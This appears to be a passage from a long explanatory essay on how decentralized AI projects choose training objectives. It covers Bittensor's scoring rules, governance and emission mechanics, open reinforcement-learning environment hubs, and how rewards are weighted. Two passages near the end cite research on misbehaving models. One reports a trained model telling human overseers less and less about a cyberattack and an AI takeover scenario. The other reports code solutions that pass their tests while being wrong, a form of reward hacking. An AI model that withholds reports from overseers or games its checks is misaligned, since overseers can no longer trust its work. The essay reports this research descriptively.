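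Subnet owners get conflicting advice about how complex a scoring rule should be. Learn Bittensor warns that miners will game a rule that is too simple, while Macrocosmos found complex rules easier to exploit. Both are plausible, because a simple rule leaves out much of what the owner cares about and a complex one has more parts that can fail. Both problems make values hard to score. "Is the answer fair?" is too vague for a validator's software to run, and a 50-item checklist gives miners more to imitate.

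Validators can also cheat by copying others' weights. Running the owner's tests costs money, but the weights that validators submit become public. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who waited for those weights, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted that. In Ana's case, such a validator would have given her 0.2 without looking at her work. Because Yuma Consensus rewards agreement, copiers could earn more per unit of stake than honest validators. In the worst case, a few validators do all the judging and the rest copy them, which concentrates control over what counts as a good answer.

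To deter validators from copying each other's weights, Bittensor encrypts the weights and publishes them only after a delay. Copiers then have old weights, and they lose money if the miners' ranking has changed in the meantime. If the ranking hardly changes, old weights are still accurate and, according to Bittensor's guide, nothing can prevent copying. This could be a problem for a subnet that paid miners for honesty, because once several miners were reliably honest, their ranking would change little from week to week and a validator could copy it safely.

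### Can outsiders read the rule?

Defenders of subnets can reply that every developer must choose a target, and that a subnet's target is at least public. A company that trains a chatbot with a private reward model can describe its goals, but outsiders can't check which answers earned a high reward. Many subnets publish their code, and the blockchain records how each one divides its rewards. A critic who suspected that a subnet paid for one-sided answers about assisted dying could look for the rule, run it on two answers, and publish the scores.

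The advantage of public scoring code is greatest for rules like Gauntlet's, which fit in a few lines of mathematics. It is smaller when another language model judges the answers, because the code then shows the judge's prompt but not why one answer scores higher than another. Even with Gauntlet, a reader would have to study FineWeb-Edu to learn what the miners were paid to predict. Publishing the rule also helps miners who want to game it.

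Publishing scoring code doesn't prove that validators ran it. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* proposes that validators attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without repeating it. Subnet owners would first have to convert their scoring rules into a special mathematical form, which is likely to be much easier for arithmetic than for a judgement about fairness.

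Someone who dislikes the rule can try to persuade the owner, start another subnet or stake TAO elsewhere. Validators can go further and together destroy the miners' rewards for a whole subnet by giving all their weight to the owner's key. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* describes this as an established way to enforce norms against malicious or irresponsible subnets. Ana could lose her income this way without breaking any rule in the owner's code if validators with enough stake decided that her subnet was harmful.

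## Who controls Bittensor's rules and rewards?

The owner of a subnet writes its scoring rule, but other people set the rules that every owner works under. Bittensor's blockchain code determines how much new TAO each subnet gets, how validators' scores become pay, and how an owner can lose a subnet. Anyone who can change that code, or shift TAO from one subnet to another, has some influence over which models the network pays for.

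### Who can change the code

Bittensor's chain has an administrator account called sudo. According to *Governance*, part of Bittensor's official documentation, upgrades and other privileged operations go through this account. A group called the Triumvirate controls it with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and any two can authorize an operation. Blockworks adds that the Triumvirate can also pause the chain and that stakeholders have no vote on upgrades. The keyholders are foundation employees whose names the foundation has not published.

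Whoever runs the machines that add new blocks of transactions also has power over the chain. Bitcoin lets anyone compete to do this, but Bittensor uses proof of authority, which lets only approved machines add blocks. According to the website Own Your Mind, the Opentensor Foundation produced every block and could halt the network alone. Blockworks' filing, from June 2026 or later, names the Rao Foundation as the operator instead.

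Splitting these powers between two foundations protects outsiders less than it might seem to, because the foundations appear to be linked through Jacob Steeves. He ran the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026, and Blockworks now lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

On paper, the Triumvirate once needed a Senate majority to approve the changes it proposed, according to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024). Senators were the validators with the most stake behind them, and small holders could choose a representative by delegating tokens to one, as Taostats' *Senate* explains. Bittensor's developers have since removed the Senate's code, and the current documentation states that there is "no on-chain voting today". Blockworks' filing still has a row for Senate members in its table of officials, although a later section says the Senate no longer exists.

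Two keyholders can replace Bittensor's code, although the delegates' charter that the Opentensor Foundation signed describes openness and decentralization as "immutably written" into it. People who objected to a change could copy the open-source software and start a rival chain, but they would have to persuade miners, validators and investors to move with them.

### From 64 voters to a market

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators formed a "root network" that decided how to divide new TAO between subnets, so a team that wanted funding had to win over a few dozen large stakeholders. On 13 February 2025, an upgrade called dynamic TAO replaced their votes with market prices. Each subnet now has its own token, called alpha, and a pool where people swap TAO for it.

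The chain adds new TAO to these pools, according to Learn Bittensor. Miners, validators and owners receive pay in alpha, which they can sell to the pool for TAO. A subnet that attracts more TAO can therefore offer miners more valuable pay.

A pool sets its price by keeping the product of its two balances constant. Take a pool of 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, where one token costs 0.100 TAO. An investor adds 100 TAO:

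before: 1,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000

after: 1,100 × 9,090.9 = 10,000,000

The investor receives the missing 909 tokens, and the price rises to 1,100 ÷ 9,090.9 = 0.121 TAO. Someone with only 10 TAO to spend would have raised it to about 0.102. Selling the tokens back would undo the increase.

Suppose there are ten subnets, all starting at a price of 0.100, and the chain divides new TAO in proportion to price. The investor's purchase raises one subnet's share from 10% to 0.121 ÷ 1.021, or 11.9%, and lowers each of the others to 9.8%. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had halved its daily issue of new TAO to 3,600, so each percentage point is worth 36 TAO a day. The investor can shift these rewards without reading any answers from the subnets' models. She has to hold the tokens for a while, though, because the chain uses a moving average of the price. In a bigger pool, she would also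 need more money for the same effect.

The people who control the code have kept changing this formula. TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes* describes a proposal that replaced price with net inflow, the TAO entering a subnet's pool minus the TAO leaving it. A subnet that lost more TAO than it took in would get nothing. The investor's 100 TAO would count when it arrived and then fade from the average, whereas under the price rule it counts until she sells. Teams could inflate their inflow by buying their own tokens, and the developers tried to close that loophole. The TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* reports that they then dropped the rule and went back to price, multiplied by a term that favoured young subnets. They removed that term in July 2026, according to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026).

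Later the same month came a bigger change, the "emission gate". Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) gives the formula. If s is a subnet's share of total demand and θ is a threshold that the chain calculates from all the shares, the subnet's new weight is

s × s³ / (s³ + θ³)

A subnet exactly at the threshold keeps half its weight, one far above it keeps almost all of it, and one far below it keeps between 1% and 5%. The chain then scales all the weights up so that they use the full supply of new TAO.

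The gate makes purchases near the threshold much more powerful. If the subnet in the example had been exactly at θ, the 21% rise in its price would have raised its weight by about 55%, with the threshold and the other subnets unchanged. In Bittensor's calculation, from a snapshot of 126 subnets, the share of the top eight rises from 32.8% to 52.7%.

Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* puts the threshold at 18th place instead of about 33rd because it accounts for subnets that destroy some or all of their miners' rewards. By its figures, a single subnet was receiving about a sixth of all new TAO on 27 July. Two numbers set how high the threshold is and how steep the cut is. Both can be changed through sudo, so two keyholders can change the formula under which investors compete for TAO.

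### How concentrated is the stake?

*Bittensor Protocol* has the most detailed measurements of who holds stake. Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, collected 6.7 million daily records for 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets. The records run from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, the day before dynamic TAO began. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

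They also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each holder's squared share. If ten people each hold a tenth, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The average index for stake across subnets was 0.138, about what seven equal holders would produce.

The 90% figure makes control look somewhat more concentrated than it was. It includes miners, who owned most of the wallets but need little stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. A validator's wallet may also hold tokens from many delegators, who can move them elsewhere. But one investor can own several wallets, in which case the figures make control look more dispersed than it is.

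Lui and Sun compare Bittensor with Bitcoin, where an attacker needs more than half of the network's computing power and has to buy machines and electricity to get it. On Bittensor, the attacker needs tokens, or an agreement with the few people who have them. Any system that bases votes on token holdings favours those who bought early or bought a lot. The paper proposes capping the stake that counts for any one wallet, which would raise the number of wallets an attacker needs. But a rich holder could divide the same tokens among more wallets, so a cap would work best if the network could tell who owned each wallet.

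Market prices were supposed to spread influence more widely after February 2025. The 2026 figures don't measure the top 1%'s holdings, so they can't show whether those have fallen. According to The TAO Daily's *The Joint Analysis That Could Reshape Conviction Before Its Next Layer Ships*, roughly 20% of TAO was in subnet pools, about 30% was unstaked and around 25% was with exchanges and custodians. On some subnets, a single outside wallet held more of the subnet's token than the owner's key did.

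Bittensor's *Releases*, the official list of upgrades, reported that nearly half of all TAO was on root in July. These figures are consistent only if some of the categories overlap, for example because exchanges stake their customers' tokens on root, or if a lot of TAO moved between the dates of the figures.

The root stake matters because large validators have recently regained some of the influence they lost in 2025. People who stake on root receive dividends from the subnets. Since July, those dividends have gone into baskets of subnet tokens that root validators manage. An August upgrade allows no more than a sixteenth in any one token. A September upgrade added a feature that would let validators swap one holding for another, but it was switched off at launch. Validators who used it would be trading in the same pools whose prices determine funding.

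### The dispute with Covenant AI

Steeves stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026, as The TAO Daily reported on the 13th. His cofounder Ala Shaabana also gave up his executive role there. According to the crypto news site BSCN, Steeves indicated that the change was mainly legal and structural and that day-to-day development would continue as before.

On 2 April, the foundation transferred nine code repositories to a new organisation called Latent 11. They included the software kit and the command-line program that people use to work with the chain. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that this "decentralization" put the network's only client software under one organisation. That is a fair concern about maintenance and security, but controlling the repositories doesn't let Latent 11 upgrade the chain, which requires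 the Triumvirate's keys.

Covenant AI, which ran three subnets, left a week later, on the evening of 9 April in New York (10 April in Europe). The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports founder Sam Dare's claim that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice and deployed changes "without process and without consensus". Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off rewards to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its community channels, and timing large token sales to pressure the company. Steeves denied cutting off the rewards. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement.

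Covenant sold too. BSCN puts the sale at about 37,000 TAO, worth over $10 million, and The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Ecosystem Recap* (2026) gives $10.2 million. The newsletter writer macrozack, who sides with Steeves, describes the holding in *Breaking of the Covenant* as subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO. If that is right, the sale would have lowered the subnets' prices, just as the investor's purchase raised one, and people who had backed Covenant's own projects would have borne the loss.

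On the day Covenant left, Tao Papers, a new website, published an analysis that it attributed to several whistleblowers. The site alleged that Steeves controlled the infrastructure from which 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 were proposed and deployed. BSCN reports that Steeves disputed the allegations and said his actions were normal participation in the network and visible on the blockchain.

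Even if the count of 38 is correct, it doesn't show who was in control. A lead developer could prepare almost every upgrade while independent keyholders read each one and sometimes refused to sign. He would have much more control if the keyholders always signed whatever he sent, or if he could use two of the keys himself. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart while the foundation keeps the keyholders' names private. Steeves's point about visibility doesn't help much either, since a decision can be recorded publicly no matter how many people made it.

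In a June essay that BSCN summarizes, Steeves conceded that Bittensor was not fully decentralized where it mattered most, but defended this as a way to keep pace with AI. He argued that Bitcoin had to resist financial control from its first day, whereas Bittensor could grow first because AI had not yet faced the same regulatory pressure. His roadmap aimed for full decentralization by around December 2027. The argument about speed has some merit, because fixing a security flaw would be slow if thousands of token holders had to vote on it. But this approach leaves Steeves and the keyholders to judge when the network no longer needs them.

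### Losing a subnet to locked stake

On the night Covenant left, Steeves announced that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership". He presented the design, called conviction, in a broadcast on 15 April, according to macrozack's *From crisis to conviction*. Until then, an owner kept a subnet indefinitely. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* points out that an owner could stop managing a subnet and still collect the owner's share of its rewards. Under the new design, holders lock a subnet's tokens in support of a key, and the lock counts for more as time passes. A challenger whose key builds up enough conviction takes over the subnet.

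One critic, known as Striker, argued that this would drive founders away. In The TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search*, he claimed that founders often keep only 9–12% of a subnet's rewards after giving investors a share, and would now have to lock tokens to keep their own project. He also thought owners could easily get around locking once traders could bet on a token's price falling. An owner could lock tokens to look committed while betting that their price would fall. Steeves planned to introduce such bets gradually during 2026.

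In response to worries about hostile takeovers, Steeves said miners and investors could lock their own tokens to support the existing owner, The TAO Daily reported. Validators could also refuse to follow a new owner. He argued that an attacker would need support from the whole base of holders, which was nearly impossible to get on a mature subnet.

The arithmetic is less reassuring. Return to the pool of 1,000 TAO and 10,000 tokens, and suppose that people hold another 20,000 tokens outside it. A challenger spends 1,000 TAO, which buys 5,000 tokens and quadruples the price. She now has 20% of the 25,000 tokens outside the pool. If she locks them permanently, her conviction after t days, as a share of those 25,000 tokens, is

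20% × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Arbos gave the 43-day rate in July. Her conviction reaches 18%, the threshold since August, after about 99 days. If the subnet is more than a year old and no other key has more conviction, she becomes its owner. In practice, the chain keeps issuing new tokens, so she would have to keep buying, and the owner would have three months to respond with locks that count immediately. Still, she only has to outbid the holders who lock their tokens, and she doesn't need the others to do anything.

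The threshold for taking over a subnet has changed twice. When takeovers became possible in July, all the locks on a subnet together had to exceed 10% of its tokens, and the key with the most conviction then won. According to Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade*, an August upgrade stopped counting burned and protocol-owned tokens, which accidentally lowered the number of locked tokens needed for a takeover. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains that the next upgrade required one key to reach 18% by itself. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* notes that this makes takeovers harder on most subnets, since other people's locks no longer help a challenger reach the threshold. Owners and challengers who had planned around the 10% rule had no vote on either change.

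### What has changed since

In May, Steeves presented the changes to conviction and governance as steps towards closing the Opentensor Foundation. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that on-chain governance would arrive that summer. By October 2026, the changes that affect money and ownership were much further along than those that would limit the keyholders.

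| Reform | State by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership by locked stake | In force since July, with a new threshold since August |
| On-chain governance | Designed, but absent from the list of releases |
| Open block production | Planned, with a target of about a year |
| Closing the Opentensor Foundation | Announced in May; its employees still held the keys in Blockworks' later filing |
| Full decentralization | Targeted for around December 2027 |

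In July, developers moved the code again, bringing the chain, client software, documentation and website together in one repository under the Rao Foundation's name. BlockEden.xyz had worried about Latent 11's control of the client software, and within about three months developers were working on that software alongside the chain. The shared repository makes upgrades easier to test and check. It also gives the Rao Foundation, where Steeves works, a central role in both writing the code and producing the blocks.

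An October upgrade lets subnet owners replace the standard split of rewards with their own. An owner can take anywhere from 0% to 33%, instead of the standard 18%, but miners must get at least 33%. The owner can change the split once a week without a vote by miners.

The planned governance system would add votes, though not many. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, describes the process:

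1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days, and two of its three members must approve.
3. A review group of at most 32 people can object. Sixteen seats go to the largest holders among the keys registered on root, and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
4. If at least 51% of the group votes against the change, it fails. If at least 75% votes for it, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it takes effect automatically after one to two days.

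If 32 different people held the seats, blocking a change would take 17 votes, so not voting would have the same effect as voting for the change. The old Senate instead required a majority to pass a change. The Triumvirate would also keep a veto over its own replacement, because changing its members is a privileged operation and would have to go through the same process.

Taostats' *Governance* (2026) describes the aim as moving decisions to "a community, democratic process". The plan would be more open than two private signatures, because everyone could see every proposal and every vote on the chain. But the seats go to large holders and to owners of expensive subnets, so a wealthy investor could influence both halves of the review group. Ordinary miners and the people who will use the models have no seats. BSCN's account of the June roadmap mentions votes for people who lock subnet tokens,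 but the August plan includes no such vote.

### From funding to values

Keyholders and investors influence a model's values by affecting who gets paid and who owns a subnet. None of them can edit those values directly. For example, Covenant AI, not the Triumvirate or the investors, chose the training data for Covenant-72B.

A takeover is the most direct way to turn money into influence over a model. Suppose a subnet pays miners for answers that lay out both sides of the assisted-dying debate. A group that wants the model to refuse questions on this topic could buy and lock enough tokens to become the subnet's owner, then publish a scoring rule that rewards refusals. Validators could refuse to run it, but they earn their income from the subnet, and some might accept a rule they dislike rather than lose that income.

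Influence through funding is slower and doesn't require anyone to care about assisted dying. Suppose a second subnet trains flattering companion chatbots. Investors expect the chatbots to sell, so they buy the subnet's token, the price rises, and the chain sends the subnet more TAO. Miners move their GPUs to the better-paid work. The even-handed assistant then has fewer miners and probably improves more slowly.

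The emission gate makes this worse for projects that few investors want. By Bittensor's own measure, the spread of funding fell from the equivalent of about 50 equally funded subnets before the gate to 22 after it. A subnet for a small language, or for a religious community that wants its own assistant, could easily fall below the threshold and lose most of its income. Bittensor's designers reasonably reply that idle subnets used to earn money for nothing, which pushed the price of starting a new one to about 1,300 TAO. If the gate brings that price down, more groups can afford to try, and a small one might manage without much TAO if it has customers or donors.

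Teams can also leave, which limits the power of whoever controls their funding. Covenant AI had already released its model under an open licence, so nothing that happened to its subnets could withdraw the weights from the public or change how the model answers. But by leaving, it gave up its place on subnet 3 and the income from it. The project that took over the subnet will choose the data for the next model that miners train there.

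## Do open collections of training environments spread the choice of objectives?

On Bittensor, a subnet's owner writes its scoring rule, and anyone who wants to replace the owner needs a lot of tokens. With an open collection of reinforcement-learning environments, anyone who can program can write a scoring rule, publish it and hope that someone trains a model on it. Prime Intellect and Nous Research each run such a collection. How far these collections spread the choice of objectives depends on who picks the environments for a training run and how much of the training each environment gets.

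### Writing down what a good answer is

According to Prime Intellect's *Overview* of its collection, an environment has tasks, a scoring rule and a harness. The harness is software that runs each attempt and gives the model its tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. Senghaas and colleagues explain that a scoring rule can combine several weighted scores, such as a check of the answer's format and a grade from another AI model.

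Suppose Ana wants models to be even-handed about assisted dying. She writes 500 questions and has a second language model, the judge, grade each answer:

score = min(F, A) − 0.5 × V

F is how well the answer puts the case for allowing assisted dying, from 0 to 1, and A is how well it puts the case against. V is 1 if the answer says which side is right and 0 if it doesn't.

| Answer | F | A | V | Score |
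|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts both cases well and recommends neither | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Puts both cases well, then recommends one | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Refuses to discuss the subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Argues well for one side only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.4 |

By choosing 0.5, Ana has decided that a refusal is better than a good one-sided argument. If she changed the minus sign to a plus, the answer that recommends a side would score highest, at 1.3, and the refusal would come last. Her rule also assumes that the dispute has two sides, so it doesn't measure the position of someone who would allow assisted dying for terminal cancer but not for depression.

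Her choice of questions is a value judgement too. If she added a question about whether the moon landings happened, the same rule would reward a model for making a good case that they didn't.

### Atropos and the Environments Hub

Nous Research released Atropos, which comes with a set of environments, in April 2025. The company's *Introducing Atropos* describes it as the part of its training software that coordinates the writing of answers across many machines. The project's description page, *Atropos*, invites contributions and gives the licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy and change the code. The company also announced a hackathon for building environments in San Francisco that May. Its *Atropos Integration $2500 Bounty* offered that sum to whoever connected Atropos to verl, another group's training library. The environments sit in one shared code repository, so its maintainers decide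 which submissions join the official set.

Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub to everyone on 27 August 2025. Creators upload separate packages under their own names without waiting for the company to accept them. In its launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), the company objects to start-ups that build environments and sell them exclusively to a few large labs. More than 30 researchers and companies had contributed during a trial the week before. The company thanks by name Groq, Hud.so, WhyPhy Labs and Arcee AI, which had also lent machines for INTELLECT-1.

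The collection grew quickly, by the counts in Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) and Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab*:

| Date | Environments | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not given | 30+ contributors in the trial |
| October 2025 | 400+ | 80+ reviewed implementations |
| February 2026 | 1,000+ | 250+ creators, 100,000+ downloads, 3,000+ training runs |
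| May 2026 | Not given | 10,000+ training runs |

By February the average creator had published about four environments. The 250 creators are few compared with everyone who will use the models, but they far outnumber the team that picked INTELLECT-1's data. The downloads are harder to interpret, because people can also use an environment to test a model without training it. By October, reviewers had checked about a fifth of the collection.

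### What the environments are about

Five lists give a rough idea of the subjects that the two companies have used or promoted:

| List | Entries | Subjects | About values, tone, honesty or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3's reinforcement-learning environments | 7 | Maths, code, science, logic, web research, software engineering (two) | 0 |
| Environments that the Hermes 4 report describes | 5 | Answer formats, explicit instructions, reasoning puzzles, data formats, tool use | 0 |
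| Subjects of community work on the Hub, October 2025 | 6 | AI research, hard benchmarks, browsing, theorem proving, subject questions, law and finance | 0 |
| Environments Prime Intellect hoped for in August 2025 | 6 | Code quality, memory, instructions, creative writing and style, reward models, data science | 1 |
| Types of environment in Atropos | 6 | Fixed datasets, games, AI or human feedback, multi-step tasks, code, images | 1 |

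Only 2 of the 30 entries clearly concern tone or values, and neither is specifically about honesty or refusals. The count is crude because some entries are single environments and others are broad types, and it reflects what the companies chose to mention. The Hub's other thousand or so environments may well include some about honesty, though its documentation, Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub*, mostly suggests tags for kinds of task, such as "math", "code" and "qa".

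Contributors could use training environments to shape a model's character directly. Nous Research used the feedback environment in Atropos to change the personality of an 8-billion-parameter model and published several results, which it called "interesting and weird personalities". A group that wanted a kinder or more argumentative model could start from the same code.

Money is one reason people mostly write something else. Prime Intellect pays bounties for environments, and it said the tasks on its first list were "intentional", meant to make INTELLECT-3 good at programming and at tasks for AI agents. By October, it was offering $100 to $500 for tasks open to everyone and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for tasks that required an application. Builders who recreate an established benchmark in the higher tier have to reproduce the scores that known models get on it. This is a sensible way to catch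 mistakes, but a new environment about assisted dying has no established scores to reproduce.

Ana could still apply to the company's residency programme, which offers a stipend and computing power for original ideas. Outside organisations can also sponsor bounties and suggest tasks. A hospice charity could pay for an environment about end-of-life questions, and so could a campaign group that wanted the model to favour its position.

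### From upload to trained model

If Ana publishes her environment on the Hub, it reaches a model in five steps:

1. She tests it on her own computer and uploads it. It stays private until she makes it public.
2. The Hub's software checks the style of the code, confirms that the environment loads, and runs a short trial.
3. A run creator puts the environment's name in a settings file, next to the starting model and the number of training steps.
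4. The model practises on Ana's questions, and her rule supplies the rewards.
5. The run creator tests the finished model and decides whether to release it.

The automatic checks in step 2 don't cover what the rule rewards, so an environment that rewarded insults would pass if its code ran. This leaves users to judge an environment's quality, but it also lets Ana publish hers without Prime Intellect agreeing with her about assisted dying.

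Ana has little control beyond that. A run creator can leave her environment out, or copy it and change the 0.5 to zero. Users can also ask for a particular version, so a correction she makes next month won't reach someone still training on the old one.

### Who chose for INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect's team chose the environments for INTELLECT-3 and adjusted how much the model trained on each. All seven environments used in the reinforcement-learning stage are in the company's own account on the Hub. The Hub held more than 500 environments by then, and Senghaas and colleagues say they used "only a small slice" of what was available.

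| Environment | Problems | Where the problems came from | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience | A rule and an AI judge |
| Maths | 21,200 | Four public collections | A rule, with an AI judge rechecking rejected answers |
| Logic | 11,600 | SynLogic | Programs adapted from SynLogic |
| Code | 8,600 | Mostly Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 | Up to 15 tests per problem |
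| Web research | 2,200 | Z.ai's DeepDive | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Software engineering (two) | Not given | Formats such as R2E-Gym and SWE-smith | The software project's own tests |

Outsiders supplied most of the problems and some of the scoring code, but had much less to do with selecting them. Most of the problems came from published research datasets, and nothing in the technical report suggests that Prime Intellect consulted the datasets' makers about INTELLECT-3. Outsiders may also have packaged some of the problems as environments, because the company accepts bounty submissions into its own repository. It hasn't published what share outsiders contributed or how much weight each environment received.

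The table suggests how much the weights matter. Leaving aside software engineering, if the team had drawn problems in proportion to the size of each collection, 40% would have been science, 29% maths and 3% web research. By changing those proportions, the team could have produced a noticeably different model from the same contributions.

The Hub's other environments played a small part in an earlier stage. Prime Intellect had DeepSeek-R1 work through tasks from some of them and used 38,400 of the results as fine-tuning examples. These examples contain 1.9 billion tokens, which is more than half of the text the team added for its second round of fine-tuning but less than 1% of all the text listed for both rounds.

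### Who chose for Hermes 4

Nous Research used environments to filter training data. According to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), models wrote several solutions to a task, and Nous discarded those that failed a checker and trained Hermes on the rest. It used "roughly a thousand" checkers, all run through Atropos.

One collection, InternBootcamp, alone covers about 1,000 reasoning tasks, so it presumably supplied most of the checkers. The team took 70,000 examples from it, about 1.4% of the 5 million in the whole dataset. A thousand checkers for logic puzzles and similar tasks can all reflect one decision about what makes an answer good, namely that it is correct.

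Hermes probably gets more of its manner from the way its training answers were written and graded. For much of the general material, software turned web pages into questions and one model answered them. A different model then graded the answers, usually on coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. The software had failed answers revised until they passed or the attempts ran out. So every accepted answer in this material, including any about assisted dying, had to pass an AI judge that used a grading guide.

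Teknium and colleagues had two methods of generating tasks across a subject, and chose between them by what they call "a vibe inspection". They also say they built detailed topic lists for subjects in which they had "a special interest". The report describes no step at which outside contributors helped choose the subjects or the judge's standards.

A collection could give contributors a formal role. OpenEnv, another framework for sharing environments, has a technical committee and public proposals for major changes, according to Hugging Face. Those arrangements cover the framework's software, but whoever trains a model with it still picks the environments.

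### A 1% share

When a run creator trains on several environments at once, the objective is roughly

J = Σ p(e) · E[r(e)]

Here p(e) is the share of training that environment e gets, and E[r(e)] is the average reward the model earns in it. The sum runs over all the environments, and the shares add up to 1. A contributor writes r(e) for one environment, while the run creator sets p(e) for all of them and gives many a share of zero.

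Suppose a run creator gives Ana's environment 1% of the training, maths 70% and programming 29%. The model starts with average rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5:

J = 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.569

If the model learned to present both cases well every time, Ana's average would double to 0.8 and J would rise by 0.004. J would rise by the same amount if the model solved about six more maths problems in every thousand. When the two improvements conflict, training will tend to favour maths.

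They may not conflict often. Maths problems don't reward a model for being one-sided about assisted dying, so it could improve at both. With batches the size of INTELLECT-3's (256 questions with 16 answers each), a 1% share is two or three of Ana's questions and about 41 answers per step, or some 41,000 graded answers over 1,000 steps. If no other environment covers contested questions, this could well be enough to change how the model handles them.

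Two details of the training method change how much influence a 1% share of the questions has. The formula in the INTELLECT-3 report weights every token equally, so longer answers count for more. If Ana's answers run to 2,000 tokens and the others to 20,000, her 1% of the questions supplies only about 0.1% of the tokens. The method also compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question whose 16 answers are all equally balanced and a lot from one that produces both fair and one-sided answers.

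Leaving a value out of the mix may also weaken it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 147 environments, with copies working in teams for a shared reward. The model still refused harmful actions almost every time. But in tests involving a cyberattack and an AI takeover, it told human overseers what was happening less and less often as training continued. The researchers suspect this was because no environment rewarded reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, a run creator who sets p(e) to zero for environments that reward honesty can't assume that the model will stay as honest as it was.

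An automated curriculum can also set the shares. Zarov and colleagues used one to decide which environments to draw from during training. The developers then choose the rule for selecting environments, and a contributor may find it even harder to know what share their environment will get.

### Faulty tests and borrowed judges

Scoring rules often reward the wrong thing, even when the task looks easy to check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined programming solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train models. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the SWE-smith solutions and 5.4% of the R2E-Gym solutions to be wrong. These rates are approximate because no person labelled the solutions. The solutions come from other models' training data, but INTELLECT-3's software-engineering environments support both formats.

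Rajan could run each solution next to a known correct one and compare what they did, but Ana has no correct answer to compare with. A model might learn to write three stock arguments for each side of any question, and the judge might keep giving it 0.8. Ana would have to read a lot of answers to notice, and another reader might not agree that anything was wrong. This difficulty gives run creators a reason to fill their mixes with maths.

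The judge's scores also reflect the views of whoever trained it. The Hub's documentation gives an example list of access keys an environment may need, including an OpenAI key "for judge model". If Ana follows the example, OpenAI's model will determine what counts as a strong argument about assisted dying. It may give frank answers lower scores if OpenAI trained it to be cautious on the subject. OpenAI could also change the rewards by updating the model, without anyone editing Ana's code.

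She can reduce these problems. A judge with public weights would stay the same for as long as she kept a copy, and several judges from different companies would be less likely to share one bias. She could also ask campaigners on both sides to grade a hundred answers and publish how often the judge agreed with them. These steps take time or money, and neither the Hub's automatic checks nor its documentation requires them.

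### Using an environment elsewhere

The best argument for open collections is that a rejected contribution remains available. If Prime Intellect leaves Ana's environment out of its next model's training, someone else can train a different model on it. If a patients' group gave it half of a small training run, the same improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 would add 0.2 to the objective, 50 times as much as at 1%. By contrast, a compute contributor who dislikes a run's objective can withdraw the GPU but leaves with nothing to reuse.

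Reuse has also become cheaper. Prime Intellect's training service, Lab, charges by the token, so customers don't have to rent a cluster. At general release, it offered 14 models from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lab trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the starting model behaves. Prime Intellect's example settings specify the model on one line and the environment on another. Nous Research has connected Atropos to Tinker, an outside training service, and says "any Atropos environment" should work there with few or no changes.

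It is unclear how often people train on environments that strangers wrote. The company says customers have used Lab for maths, code, browsing, games, customer support and business tasks, but its count of more than 10,000 runs doesn't separate those on a customer's own environment from those on someone else's. Many of the runs were probably short experiments that never produced a model anyone used.

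Ana can use her environment without a training run because it also works as a test. The day she finishes it, she can run her 500 questions on INTELLECT-3, Hermes 4 and a company's closed model, and publish the scores. The developers could ignore the scores, but people choosing between the models could use them to compare.

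## What do Nous Research's Hermes models mean by "steerable" and "neutrally aligned"?

Ana's environment changes a model only if someone trains on it. Nous Research's Hermes models offer a quicker way to get different behaviour. They are meant to take on whatever values, persona or viewpoint a prompt describes, so Ana could put her standard for discussing assisted dying in the prompt.

Nous Research calls a model *steerable* if it readily changes its behaviour when its instructions change, and *neutrally aligned* if it follows instructions without adding moral judgements of its own. A model can be steerable without being neutrally aligned, for example if it will play any character but ends every speech with a warning.

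### From "latent thoughtcrime" to "aligned to you"

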